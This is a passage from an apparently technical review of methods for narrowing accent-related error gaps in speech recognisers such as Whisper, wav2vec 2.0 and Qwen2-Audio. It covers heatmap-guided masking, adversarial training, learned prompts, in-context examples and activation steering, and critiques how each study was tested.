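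Sameti and colleagues set thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a masking probability for each. To see how such a rule works, suppose that a cell has an 80% chance of masking if its heat is above 0.7, a 50% chance between 0.5 and 0.7, a 20% chance between 0.3 and 0.5, and no chance below that. Suppose also that the classifier has two filters, with weights α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.25. Four cells might then have these values:

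| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | 0.5 × A₁ − 0.25 × A₂ | Heat | Chance of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| b | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| c | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |
| d | 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0% |

This rule masks an average of 1.5 of the four cells. One copy of the recording might lose cells a and c, and another only cell b. The random draw is useful because the cells that reveal an accent also help to distinguish words. If the rule always masked the hottest cells, some words might become unrecognisable in every copy.

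Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse. In the image networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the heatmap had only 14 by 14 values before it was enlarged. If an accent classifier shrank both axes of a spectrogram sixteenfold, the 80 frequency bands would become five, and each value would cover 160 milliseconds, longer than many vowels. A mask based on such a heatmap could not remove one stripe of a vowel and leave the next.

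The heatmaps are also imperfect guides to what a classifier uses. Selvaraju and colleagues compared them with a more direct test, in which they covered patches of an image and measured how much the classifier's score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for the other techniques they tested. A simple check for speech would be to run the accent classifier on the masked spectrograms. If the masks hide the accent, the classifier's accuracy should fall much further than with random masks of the same total area.

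### Training with the masked copies

Sameti and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on both the original spectrograms and the masked copies. Each copy has the same correct transcript as its original, so Whisper learns to produce the right words even when the cells most typical of an accent are missing.

Masking happens only during training. In use, the fine-tuned recogniser receives the complete spectrogram. Users don't have to state their accent, and the system doesn't have to run the classifier or compute a heatmap.

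For the same reason, the method does not remove accent from the recogniser's input. Sameti and colleagues describe their approach as accent-invariant, but a lower WER does not establish that. To test this, researchers could train a new classifier to predict accent from Whisper's internal representations before and after fine-tuning. If the classifier does equally well in both cases, Whisper has become more accurate without becoming less sensitive to accent.

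### What happened to the error rates

The English experiment used Whisper-tiny, the smallest Whisper model, which has 39 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). The baseline was Whisper-tiny fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. One of the test sets, CommonAccent, consists of Common Voice recordings with accent labels.

| English test set | Baseline WER | WER with masked copies | Gap from standard before | Gap after |
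|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accent | 7.0% | 6.8% | – | – |
| Accented speech | 26.1% | 23.4% | 19.1 points | 16.6 points |
| Unseen accents | 29.3% | 26.7% | 22.3 points | 19.9 points |
| CommonAccent | 36.3% | 34.8% | 29.3 points | 28.0 points |

WER fell on all four test sets, so the gaps narrowed without recognition of standard speech getting worse. The ratio of accented to standard WER also fell, from 3.7 to 3.4, and the ratio for unseen accents fell from 4.2 to 3.9. On CommonAccent the ratio hardly changed, going from 5.2 to 5.1.

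In Persian, recognition of the standard accent may have worsened slightly. With the medium version of Whisper, which has 769 million parameters, WER fell from 70.4% to 67.5% for accented speech but rose from 30.7% to 31.1% for standard speech. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, from 39.7 to 36.4, and 0.4 of those points came from the increase in WER for standard speech.

Whether the change lowers the overall WER depends on who uses the recogniser. If standard speakers produce a share s of all the words, the overall WER changes by

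0.4 × s − 2.9 × (1 − s) points.

This is negative unless s exceeds 2.9/3.3, or about 88%. A service whose users nearly all speak standard Persian would therefore become slightly less accurate overall, while one whose users have a wider mix of accents would improve. Speakers with other accents would benefit little in practice, because the recogniser still gets about two-thirds of their words wrong.

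Chance could account for some of these changes, since Sameti and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds. Ginjala and colleagues measured a spread between seeds on Common Voice that was several times as large as the 1.5-point gain on CommonAccent. The spread for Whisper-tiny may be smaller, but one run is weak evidence for so small a gain. The other English test sets provide limited additional support, because a lucky run could improve the results on all of them at once. The Persian experiment is more useful because it required separate training and WER on accented speech also fell.

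The English results may also not apply to stronger recognisers. Radford and colleagues trained the original Whisper models without masking or otherwise altering the recordings, and added SpecAugment only for the second large version. Whisper-tiny had therefore not been trained with masks before, so masking may have helped it more than it would help a model already trained with random masks.

A larger model may also help more than the masks do. The large version of Whisper has about 40 times as many parameters as Whisper-tiny. Sanabria and colleagues report that its WER was below 20% on both parts of EdAcc without fine-tuning. This is only roughly comparable with the 23.4% that Whisper-tiny reached on accented speech, because the recordings and scoring may differ.

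### Accent or recording conditions

The English classifier learned the standard accent from LibriSpeech's audiobook readings and the other accents from EdAcc's video calls, which have both speakers on one audio channel. It could therefore separate standard from accented speech by detecting the sound of a video call, the pace of conversation or a second voice in the background. Its heatmap would then mark the cells that reveal which dataset a recording came from, and the masks would hide those cells.

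Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same search engine but was only 82% accurate on a more balanced test set. Heatmaps showed that it had wrongly learned to rely on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

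They found the problem by looking at the heatmaps. In the masking method, software turns each heatmap directly into a mask, so such a mistake could go unnoticed. WER might even fall, because hiding signs of the recording conditions could help Whisper transcribe unfamiliar recordings, whatever the speakers' accents.

He and Beigi's tests on new speakers and other collections suggested that accent classifiers are prone to such mistakes. In the research proposal *De-Speakerizing Accented ASR*, Sun (2026) argues that features meant to capture accent can inadvertently encode who is speaking.

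The classifier's overall accuracy in English, 74.6%, does not rule this out. If half the test recordings came from LibriSpeech and the classifier identified all of them as standard, it would have been right about only 49% of the EdAcc recordings. Whatever the true proportions, it mislabeled about one recording in four, and the heatmap for a wrong label marks the evidence for an accent that the speaker does not have.

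*AccentCL* includes a remedy for differences between collections. During training, its classifier represents each recording as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each accent, a penalty compares the average embedding in one collection with the average across all collections:

penalty = average of ‖μ(accent, collection) − μ(accent)‖².

The penalty is small when, for instance, Indian English has a similar average embedding in every collection. Removing it lowered the classifier's balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over accents) from 79.6% to 72.8% on collections outside its training data, but raised it slightly on the full test set, from 77.1% to 77.7%. Testing only on the full set would not have shown the benefit, although these figures come from a single seed.

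The penalty works only for accents that appear in at least two collections. It could not have helped the English classifier in the masking experiment, because the standard accent came from one collection and the other accents came from another.

A better design would use EdAcc alone, since its speakers include people with US and southern British accents. If these speakers formed the standard class, the classifier would have to distinguish them from other speakers recorded in the same kind of video call. Each speaker also read the same short passage aloud before the conversation, so researchers could compare heatmaps for different accents on identical words.

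This problem may affect the Persian experiment less, because Sameti and colleagues collected a new dataset covering several regional accents. If they recorded the standard and regional accents in the same way, the classifier could not have relied on differences between collections.

### Whether the position of the masks matters

The method hides part of the spectrogram, uses a classifier to choose which cells to hide by selecting those it identifies as revealing accent, and adds extra copies of the recordings. Any of these changes could lower WER, but only the choice of cells has anything to do with accent.

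Sameti and colleagues included a SpecAugment baseline, but comparing the two methods' WERs cannot isolate the effect of where the masks are placed. SpecAugment hides whole frequency bands and whole stretches of time, while a heatmap can mark patches of any shape. The two methods may also hide different amounts of the spectrogram, and too much masking can hurt accuracy.

A better control would use random masks with the same total area and similar shapes. An easy way to make them is to apply one recording's mask to another recording, which preserves the mask's area and shape but not its alignment with the speech. The control should also use the same number of copies and training steps. If the accent-based masks still give a lower WER over several seeds, the heatmap is helping.

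Such controls matter because an accent method can seem to remove many errors when ordinary training would have removed as many. An experiment in *The Matching Principle* (2026) shows this. It fine-tuned Whisper-small on a small sample of LibriSpeech, with a penalty meant to make the model less sensitive to accent-like variation. WER was 14.63%, compared with 23.26% for the baseline, but a version with a deliberately wrong penalty reached 14.03%, and ordinary training with a second seed and no penalty reached 13.91%. The intended penalty did change the model's internal representations in the expected way, more than the wrong one did, but it did not produce the lowest WER. The experiment used an artificial stand-in for accent, so it isn't evidence against masking accent cues.

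Masking might also improve if it took into account which cells the words depend on. *ImportantAug* (2021) used maps of the regions that matter for recognising spoken commands to guide its changes to the training data. A combined method could calculate one map for accent and another for words, then mask only the cells that score high for accent and low for words. Finding few such cells would indicate that the spectrogram is a poor place to separate accent from words.

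### Which data the accents were unseen in

WER fell almost as much for unseen accents (2.6 points) as for the other accented speech (2.7 points). If the method works equally well for unseen accents, that would be its most valuable property, because no developer can collect recordings of every accent.

The result depends on which data the "unseen" accents were missing from. Whisper's original training data very probably included all the accents in these tests, so "unseen" can only mean absent from the classifier's training data, the fine-tuning data, or both. Whisper can still learn an accent that is new to the classifier if it appears in the fine-tuning recordings.

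EdAcc has no training set, which makes it difficult to keep training and test data apart. Hugging Face's *EdAcc* documentation lists only 9,848 validation clips and 9,289 test clips, so anyone who trains a classifier on EdAcc must use recordings meant for evaluation. Sanabria and colleagues divided the collection by conversation, with 31 conversations in one part and 30 in the other, and no speaker appears in both. Training a classifier on one part and testing a recogniser on the other would therefore keep the speakers separate.

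Shuffling the clips would undo this separation, because an average conversation has more than 300 clips, all with the same two voices and the same microphones.

The explanation for the gain on accented speech also depends on which recordings were masked. If Sameti and colleagues' masked copies all came from LibriSpeech, the fine-tuning data added no accented speech, and the gain must come from the masks or the extra copies. The heatmaps for LibriSpeech recordings would mainly mark the features the classifier uses to identify the standard accent, so Whisper would learn to transcribe speech without them. This could plausibly help speakers of many other accents at once.

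If the copies included EdAcc conversations, the gain could come simply from extra training on accented speech and video calls. A fair baseline would then need to include the same conversations without masks. Sameti and colleagues have published their code and their Persian recordings, so other researchers can run both this comparison and the one with random masks.

### Later uses of masking

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment as of December 2026. The closest later method, from *Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech* (2026), is for speech synthesis systems that imitate a person's voice in another language and tend to copy the accent too. In a Spanish-to-English test, masking reduced the measured accent from 4.28 to between 0.22 and 0.45, depending on the version.

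The masks also removed part of what makes a voice recognisable. Timbre, or voice quality, changed in 1.5% of outputs without masks and in between 10.8% and 45.3% with them. The version with the least accent changed the timbre most often. A recogniser doesn't need the speaker's timbre, but masks that remove accent may damage the words in a similar way.

Researchers can also choose whose speech to mask instead of which cells. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) applied SpecAugment only to recordings of learners with a low level of English, because the training set contained few of them. As in the experiment by Sameti and colleagues, the masks were used only in training. The researchers preferred masks to speed changes because they expected short masks to preserve the signs of a learner's proficiency. Accent differs from proficiency, but both affect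 a whole recording, so a few short masks are unlikely to hide either.

Other researchers have changed the recogniser's internal representations instead of the spectrogram. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how accented speech shifts these representations at each layer of the encoder. The accent information was concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers. They lowered WER for eight accents by adjusting the representations while the model was in use, without retraining it. Accent may therefore be easier to isolate after several layers of processing than in the original spectrogram.

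## Is it better to remove accent information or to supply it?

Engineers can mask the spectrogram to make a recogniser depend less on accent, or give the recogniser more information about the accent so that it can treat the same sound differently for different speakers. Supplying information has worked better for recognisers that are already trained. Subtracting accent information from one such recogniser brought no benefit, while learned prompts and example recordings lowered WER for many non-native speakers. The choice is less clear during training, because a recogniser can learn to use accent cues first and discard them afterwards.

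### Why accent and words are hard to separate

In much of the American South, several vowels have moved away from their positions in other American accents, a change linguists call the Southern Vowel Shift. It is most advanced in rural Appalachia, according to *On the Southern Shift in Appalachian English*. It began when the vowel of "ride" lost its glide, which makes the word sound a little like "rod" to outsiders. Other vowels then moved too. For example, the linguist Michael Montgomery says that "fist" sounds like "feest" and "feast" sounds like "faced".

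A recogniser trained mostly on other American accents may transcribe an Appalachian "feast" as "faced". Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how often vowel shifts like this cause errors. They recorded people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and a second passage, and ran the recordings through DARLA, an automatic transcription tool for linguists. DARLA misidentified more vowels in the Tennessee recordings, where the shift accounted for 50.2% of the errors. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, also linked errors to vowel quality when they tested four commercial recognisers on speakers from four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest.

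A simplified example shows why removing the accent is difficult. Suppose one number inside the recogniser represents tongue height in a vowel, and Appalachian speakers pronounce both "feast" and "faced" one unit lower than standard speakers do.

| Speaker and word | Original value | After removing half | After raising Appalachian vowels by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard "feast" | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Standard "faced" | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
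| Appalachian "feast" | 2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Appalachian "faced" | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

One way to try to remove accent information is to halve the number, since it helps to identify the accent. This brings the accents closer together, but also the two words, and an Appalachian "feast" still has the same value as a standard "faced". Raising the Appalachian vowels by one unit lines up the accents and keeps the words apart. However, this works only if the system can identify Appalachian speakers, because the same adjustment would turn a standard speaker's "faced" into "feast".

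Real recognisers have hundreds of such numbers at every layer, and the rest of the sentence usually makes clear whether the word was "feast" or "faced". Removing accent would not harm recognition if some of the numbers carried accent and others carried the words, but the evidence suggests that the two partly overlap. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026), which concerns speech synthesis, tracked information about accent, speech sounds and speaker identity through the layers of speech models. The pattern for accent fell between those for speech sounds and speaker identity, as expected if an accent consists partly of systematic differences in vowels and consonants and partly of personal habits.

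### Subtracting accent from a trained recogniser

In *ACES*, Swapnil Parekh directly tested removing accent information from the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, a speech recogniser that has 12 layers and represents each moment of speech with 768 numbers. Parekh took 100 Common Voice recordings for each of seven accents, averaged each recording's representation over time, and trained a simple classifier to predict the accent from the averages. The classifier gave a set of directions along which the accents differ. At the third layer, eight directions were enough to identify the accent with 96.3% accuracy.

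Parekh then shrank the recogniser's representations along these directions while it was in use:

e′ = e − 0.5 × U Uᵀ e.

Here e is the representation and U is a grid of numbers whose eight columns are the accent directions. The product Uᵀe gives the length of e along each direction. Multiplying by U converts those eight lengths back into a list of 768 numbers, which is the part of e that lies along the accent directions. The formula subtracts half of that part and leaves the rest of e unchanged.

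| Accent | WER before | WER after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 19.4% | 19.3% | −0.1 |
| African | 27.1% | 27.5% | +0.4 |
| Bermuda | 30.9% | 30.8% | −0.1 |
| Singapore | 31.9% | 32.2% | +0.3 |
| Wales | 39.4% | 40.1% | +0.7 |
| Malaysia | 39.8% | 40.4% | +0.6 |
| Indian | 40.7% | 41.0% | +0.3 |
| Mean | 32.7% | 33.0% | +0.3 |
| Gap | 21.3 points | 21.7 points | +0.4 |

Parekh concludes that the accent directions overlap with the features that distinguish words, and that weakening those features reduces accuracy most for accents the recogniser could already barely handle. The table fits this explanation, but the changes are tiny. If the sentences averaged ten words, each accent had about 1,000 words, and the increase for Wales amounts to seven more errors, which a few difficult recordings could produce. The test is better evidence that the subtraction did not help, since a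 large benefit would have been visible even with 100 recordings per accent.

*ACES* does not test whether subtracting eight random directions raises WER less than subtracting the accent directions, so its results don't show that removing accent information caused the harm. The accent directions were also not very stable. When Parekh estimated them from two random halves of the data, the two sets differed by about 50°, where 0° means identical directions and 90° means unrelated ones.

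Halving a number also does not destroy information, because a later layer could in principle double it. But the layers of a recogniser that has already been trained cannot adapt to do this. The experiment therefore shows what happens when accent information is weaker than it was during training, not how a recogniser would perform if it had been trained to work without it.

### Erasing gender

Removing information about gender has sometimes reduced accuracy very little. In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) applied a technique called LEACE to every layer of the model in turn, from first to last. LEACE makes the smallest change that gives recordings of men and women the same average representation, so that a linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers, cannot tell the two groups apart.

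In a large version of wav2vec 2.0, WER rose only from 2.76% to 2.77% on LibriSpeech and from 23.96% to 24.18% on TIMIT, a collection of sentences read in various American dialects. The WER of HuBERT, a similar model, rose more, from 2.07% to 2.90% on LibriSpeech and from 19.23% to 21.57% on TIMIT. HuBERT's increase on LibriSpeech is 40% of its original WER, which is substantial, although Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as minimal.

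The gender information was also hard to erase in the early layers. Traces remained that a linear classifier could not detect, and each early layer turned them back into a form the classifier could detect. Only the last two layers did not restore the information. In those layers, Krishnan and colleagues found that gender was concentrated at the very beginning and end of each recording, which are often silent, so erasing it did little damage to the words.

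Erasing gender information from wav2vec 2.0 raised the error rate by 0.2 points on TIMIT, similar to the 0.3-point rise from removing accent information in *ACES*. The gender experiment made a much stronger change, at every layer instead of one, so the small rise suggests that gender overlaps less with the words than accent does. But the two studies used different versions of the model and different recordings, and the HuBERT result suggests the opposite. Krishnan and colleagues did not report WER separately for men and women, so their experiment doesn't show whether erasing gender would narrow a gap.

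### Removing accent during training

An older approach trains the recogniser and an accent classifier against each other. One network uses the encoder's output to produce the transcript, and the classifier uses it to guess the accent. Training improves the classifier in the usual way, but it changes the encoder so that the classifier does worse. *REDAT* (2020), a study from Amazon, gives the rule for updating the encoder's weights θ:

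θ ← θ − α × (∂L_words/∂θ − λ × ∂L_accent/∂θ).

L_words measures the errors in the transcript, and L_accent measures the classifier's errors. Each derivative gives the direction in which the corresponding errors grow fastest, α sets the size of the step, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the accent. Subtracting the first derivative reduces transcription errors. The minus sign in front of λ reverses the second derivative's effect, so the encoder changes in a way that increases the classifier's errors.

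This technique, called domain adversarial training, doesn't require transcripts of the accented speech. The classifier only needs labels showing which recordings have an accent. *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) combined transcribed recordings of standard Mandarin with untranscribed recordings of three regional accents. The technique lowered the character error rate, which counts characters instead of words, by up to 7.45% relative to training on the standard recordings alone. A reduction of that size would lower an error rate of 20% to about 18.5%.

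In the version that *Best of Both Worlds* (2021) describes, the untranscribed recordings affect the encoder only through the accent classifier. Setting λ to zero therefore removes them from the encoder's training, which makes the adversarial term's contribution easy to measure.

Removal may work better here than in a finished recogniser because the encoder can still change. In the simplified example, the encoder could identify a speaker as Appalachian from the surrounding words, raise that speaker's vowels by one unit, and produce the same representation of "feast" for everyone. That representation would contain less accent information, but the encoder would have needed accent information to produce it. If the encoder does work this way, hiding accent cues in the spectrogram removes them before it can use them.

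Reversing the sign of λ in the formula gives the opposite method, multi-task learning, which trains the encoder to make the accent easy to identify. This allows an unusually direct comparison of the two strategies, and the 2018 study found that adversarial training did better. The comparison is limited, however, because multi-task learning encourages the encoder to preserve accent information but gives the recogniser no new information about the speaker during recognition.

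### Accent labels and embeddings

The simplest way to supply accent is to attach a label to the speech features. For seven accents, the label could be a list of seven numbers, with a 1 for the speaker's accent and 0 for the others, repeated at every moment of the recording. During training, the recogniser can learn to interpret the vowel of "feast" differently depending on the label. Researchers at Amazon tried similar labels for groups of speakers in a study that also changed the mix of training data.

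Unlike a label, an embedding from an accent classifier can at least roughly describe an accent that is missing from the list of labels, because similar accents tend to have similar embeddings and a new accent might fall between two familiar ones. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that earlier researchers combined accent embeddings with multi-task learning to make recognition of unseen accents more robust. However, if the classifier has learned to recognise microphones, the embedding will describe the microphone instead of the accent.

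Recognisers built on language models can also receive the label in words. Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, prompted Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal with the information that a recording came from a non-native speaker. WER fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points. It also fell for native speakers, for whom the label was false, so the instruction may have helped for reasons unrelated to accent. An instruction of the same length that named the wrong accent would be a useful control.

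### Learned prompts

*INTapt* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) adds a prompt made of numbers instead of words. A small network computes 40 extra positions from each recording, and these go in front of the audio features. HuBERT then processes the prompt and the speech together. Its weights stay fixed, so it keeps everything it learned about standard speech.

Training has two steps. In the first, Yoon and colleagues train a network to extract an accent feature, z, from HuBERT's third layer. The feature must be good enough to identify the speaker's first language. It must also predict how badly HuBERT will do on the recording, which serves as a rough measure of how strong the accent is. In the second step, they train the network that writes the prompt to minimise

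L_words(p, a) + λ × I(z′, z).

Here p is the prompt, a is the audio, and z′ is the accent feature after the prompt is combined with the audio. I is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much z′ reveals about z. The first term rewards accurate transcripts, and the second rewards prompts that make the original accent harder to detect. INTapt therefore combines both strategies by giving the recogniser an extra input that depends on the accent and training that input partly to hide the accent.

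The experiment used L2-ARCTIC. The training set included all the available recordings from Mandarin and Hindi speakers, half of those from Vietnamese and Korean speakers, and none from Spanish and Arabic speakers. The table gives the WER in percent for the smaller of two HuBERT models.

| First language | Original | Fine-tuned | Prompt without accent term | INTapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 18.71 | 15.46 | 13.93 | 13.09 |
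| Hindi | 8.80 | 7.91 | 7.20 | 6.64 |
| Vietnamese | 25.80 | 22.26 | 21.93 | 21.25 |
| Korean | 10.98 | 9.95 | 9.69 | 8.97 |
| Spanish (unseen) | 14.12 | 14.19 | 12.64 | 12.18 |
| Arabic (unseen) | 14.92 | 13.94 | 12.38 | 11.92 |
| All | 15.55 | 13.95 | 12.96 | 12.34 |

INTapt had the lowest WER for every first language. Most of the improvement came from the prompt, which gives the recogniser a helpful extra input, rather than from the accent term, which hides the accent. The prompt alone lowered overall WER by 2.6 points, and the accent term lowered it by another 0.6. With the larger HuBERT model, the reductions were 3.3 and 0.4 points, and the accent term slightly raised WER for Arabic speakers.

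Yoon and colleagues divided the data by sentence, so speakers of the four languages in the training set probably appeared in both training and test. The prompt could have adapted to their individual voices. That cannot explain the results for Spanish and Arabic speakers, none of whom were in the training set. WER fell by a relative 14% for Spanish and 20% for Arabic, compared with 18% for both Vietnamese and Korean.

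INTapt raised WER on LibriSpeech, whose readers are mainly native speakers, from 3.29% to 3.66%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the non-native recordings raised it to 9.10%. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between L2-ARCTIC and LibriSpeech the most, from 11 or 12 points, depending on the size of HuBERT, to about 5. INTapt narrowed it only to 7 or 9. Fine-tuning therefore looks better if only the gap is considered, but it was less accurate than INTapt for both native and non-native speakers.

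### Example recordings

A language-model recogniser can also learn about a speaker from examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The user supplies a few short recordings with correct transcripts, followed by the recording to transcribe. The examples convey the accent without naming it, along with the speaker's voice, the microphone and the kind of sentence to expect.

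Roll and colleagues gave Phi-4-Multimodal up to 12 examples, about 50 seconds of speech, from the same speaker or from others with the same accent. Across 36 speakers in three collections, WER fell by an average of 1.2 points, or 19.7% in relative terms. Without one Spanish-heritage speaker, whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%, the average improvement would be slightly under 0.6 points.

L2-ARCTIC and CMU-ARCTIC use the same sentences, so accents can be compared fairly across them. With examples, WER fell from 6.5% to 6.2% for the non-native speakers in L2-ARCTIC and from 2.0% to 1.5% for the US speakers in CMU-ARCTIC. The gap between the two groups grew slightly, from 4.5 points to 4.7, and the ratio rose from 3.3 to 4.1. For the Indian speakers in CMU-ARCTIC, the gap with US speakers narrowed from 1.2 points to 0.4. Roll and colleagues' suggestion that examples help to narrow the gap with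 US English therefore holds for the Indian speakers but not for the larger group of non-native speakers.

Giving the model one example instead of none raised WER on L2-ARCTIC from 6.5% to 10.5%. Korean speakers' WER jumped to about 15% with two, four or five examples before settling near 4%. Roll and colleagues think this happened because the model's training had not included this format, so the model first had to infer what the examples were for. Putting the word "Transcription" before each example's transcript made the results steadier.

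In *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2026) tested six recognisers on L2-ARCTIC to find out what makes an example useful. They varied who spoke the examples and how closely the words resembled those in the target sentence. Random sentences from other speakers barely helped, while those from the same speaker gave a small, consistent improvement. Sentences from the same speaker that shared words with the target worked best, and giving the system four of them lowered WER by a relative 25% to 30%.

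Those figures are an upper limit, because Meng and colleagues chose the examples using the correct transcript of the target speech. When they used the recogniser's first transcript instead, the improvement was at most 23%. The improvement was also smaller on LibriSpeech and on recordings of meetings. On the meeting recordings, Phi-4-Multimodal sometimes copied the example transcripts instead of transcribing the new speech.

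Copying can also inflate a result. In *TICL*, Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025) reported that giving Phi-4-Multimodal four examples, chosen by the similarity of their text, lowered its WER on L2-ARCTIC from 8.47% to 2.62%. All the speakers in that collection read the same sentences, and Zheng and colleagues do not mention excluding identical ones. The closest match could therefore be another person reading the sentence that the model had to transcribe. When Meng and colleagues deliberately supplied the target recording and its transcript as the example, WER fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The *TICL* method lowered WER less on the English part of Common Voice, from 7.56% to 6.45%.

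### Shifting accented speech towards the standard

Activation steering also leaves the recogniser's weights alone. Sun and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the technique, average a layer's representations over many recordings of an accent and over recordings of the same sentences in standard English. The difference between the two averages is a direction, d, that points from the accent to the standard. While the recogniser is working, they add a multiple of this direction at every moment of the recording:

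H′ = H + α × d/‖d‖.

H is the layer's output. Dividing d by its length means that only α controls the size of the shift. The last column of the simplified example shows this adjustment. Every word moves by the same amount, so the differences between one speaker's words stay the same, whereas the subtraction in *ACES* also shrinks them.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-Audio, an Alibaba model with a 32-layer audio encoder. They compared the method with fine-tuning a small number of added weights.

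| Accent | Original WER | With steering | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 26.7% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| South African | 29.9% | 4.4% | 27.1% |
| Canadian | 37.3% | 3.5% | 32.6% |
| Northern Irish | 36.3% | 6.6% | 31.6% |
| Irish | 31.9% | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Hindi | 14.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 15.3% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Steering did better than fine-tuning for the five native accents, which had between 44 and 197 training examples each. Fine-tuning did better for the three non-native accents, which had about 800 each. An engineer with few recordings of an accent might therefore prefer steering, if the gains are real.

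The gains would probably be much smaller in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues chose half of the test recordings because the original model had made errors on them and the other half because it had made none, so the original error rates are not typical of these accents. If the two halves contained similar numbers of words, the model had a WER of about 75% on the difficult Canadian recordings. Canadian vowels are unlikely to cause that many errors. The model may have had a more basic failure, such as answering the speaker instead of transcribing, and almost any disturbance might have stopped it. A shift of the same size in a random direction would test this.

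They also tried every layer at four strengths, 128 combinations in all, on the same recordings they used for the final comparison. Picking the best combination from these results favours whichever one happened to suit those recordings. Choosing the layer and strength on a separate set of speakers would avoid this problem.

The evidence for the non-native accents has two further weaknesses. L2-ARCTIC has four speakers per first language, so reserving a fifth of them for the test leaves about one test speaker for each language. The standard speakers came from a separate collection, CMU-ARCTIC, so the direction from accented to standard speech may partly reflect a change of microphone. The microphone problem doesn't affect the native accents, because their recordings and the standard ones come from the same collection.

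### What the system must know about the speaker

The methods differ in what they require whenever someone uses the recogniser, and few studies measured the effect on standard speech.

| Method | Needed from each speaker | Change in WER for standard speech |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction (*ACES*) | Nothing | −0.1 points, US accent |
| "Non-native" label in words | Nothing, if everyone gets the same label | Small decrease |
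| Learned prompt (INTapt) | Nothing beyond the recording | +0.4 points, LibriSpeech |
| Twelve examples | Transcribed recordings of the speaker or accent | About −0.5 points, US accent |
| Activation steering | The accent, to choose a direction | No result reported |

The missing result matters for steering because someone has to decide which speakers to steer. Suppose the right direction lowers a speaker's WER by g points and a wrong one raises it by h. If an accent classifier is correct with probability p, steering helps on average when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × h. He and Beigi measured 81.4% accuracy on new speakers from a familiar collection. At that accuracy, steering would help on average as long as the harm from a wrong direction was less than about four times the benefit from a right one. A public classifier achieved 44.5% on other collections, and at that accuracy the harm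 would have to be smaller than the benefit.

Speakers with standard accents cannot gain from this arrangement because they need no shift, and any mistake by the classifier can only make their transcripts worse. Steering only when the classifier is confident could limit the damage, but it would also deny help to people whose accents are hard to classify.

Steering also assumes that standard speech is the right target. Lin and colleagues criticise speech systems that treat other ways of speaking as deviations to correct. The shift happens inside the recogniser and doesn't change anyone's voice, so the narrower practical objection is that steering makes an accent easier to recognise only by making it resemble the standard.

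With example recordings, nobody has to name an accent or choose a target, but someone must transcribe the recordings correctly. A dictation program could get these transcripts from the corrections a user already makes. A call centre that speaks to each customer once would have to use examples from other people with a similar accent, so it would still need to identify the customer's accent.

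## What happens when the audio itself is altered?

Engineers can alter speech just before recognition, so that an unfamiliar voice sounds more like the voices the recogniser was trained on. They can also add altered copies of recordings to the training data, so that the recogniser is trained on more kinds of voices. Adding altered copies has worked better. It has lowered WER for women and for non-native speakers with little increase for other speakers, although real recordings of non-native speakers helped much more. Altering speech before recognition has narrowed some gaps, but overall WER usually rose.

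### What each alteration changes

Speech begins as a buzz from the vocal folds, and the rate of the buzz sets the pitch. The throat and mouth then strengthen certain frequencies, called formants, which appear as stripes in a vowel's spectrogram. Formants depend on the position of the tongue, which distinguishes one vowel from another, and on the length of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. Women have shorter vocal tracts than men on average, so their formants are higher.

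| Alteration | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Background noise | Everything about the speech |
| Speed change | Tempo, usually with pitch and formants | Words and accent |
| Time-stretching | Tempo | Words, accent and voice |
| Pitch and formant shifting | Pitch, formants or both | Words, accent and tempo |
| Vocal tract length normalisation | The scale of the frequency axis | Words, accent and tempo |
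| Voice conversion | Whose voice it is | Words and accent |
| Accent conversion | Pronunciation and often rhythm | Words and voice |

The simplest way to change speed is to play the recording faster or slower. At 1.1 times the original speed, pitch and formants also rise by 10%. Vocal tract length normalisation stretches or squeezes the frequency axis of each speaker's audio to cancel differences in vocal tract size. Vocal tract length perturbation stretches the axis by a random amount to make the training data more varied.

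Voice conversion and accent conversion are easy to confuse. If a Spanish woman records a sentence in Dutch, voice conversion can make it sound like another person with the same Spanish accent, while accent conversion can make it sound like her with a native Dutch accent. Lin and colleagues point out that, in practice, conversion systems also disturb the rhythm and speed of speech.

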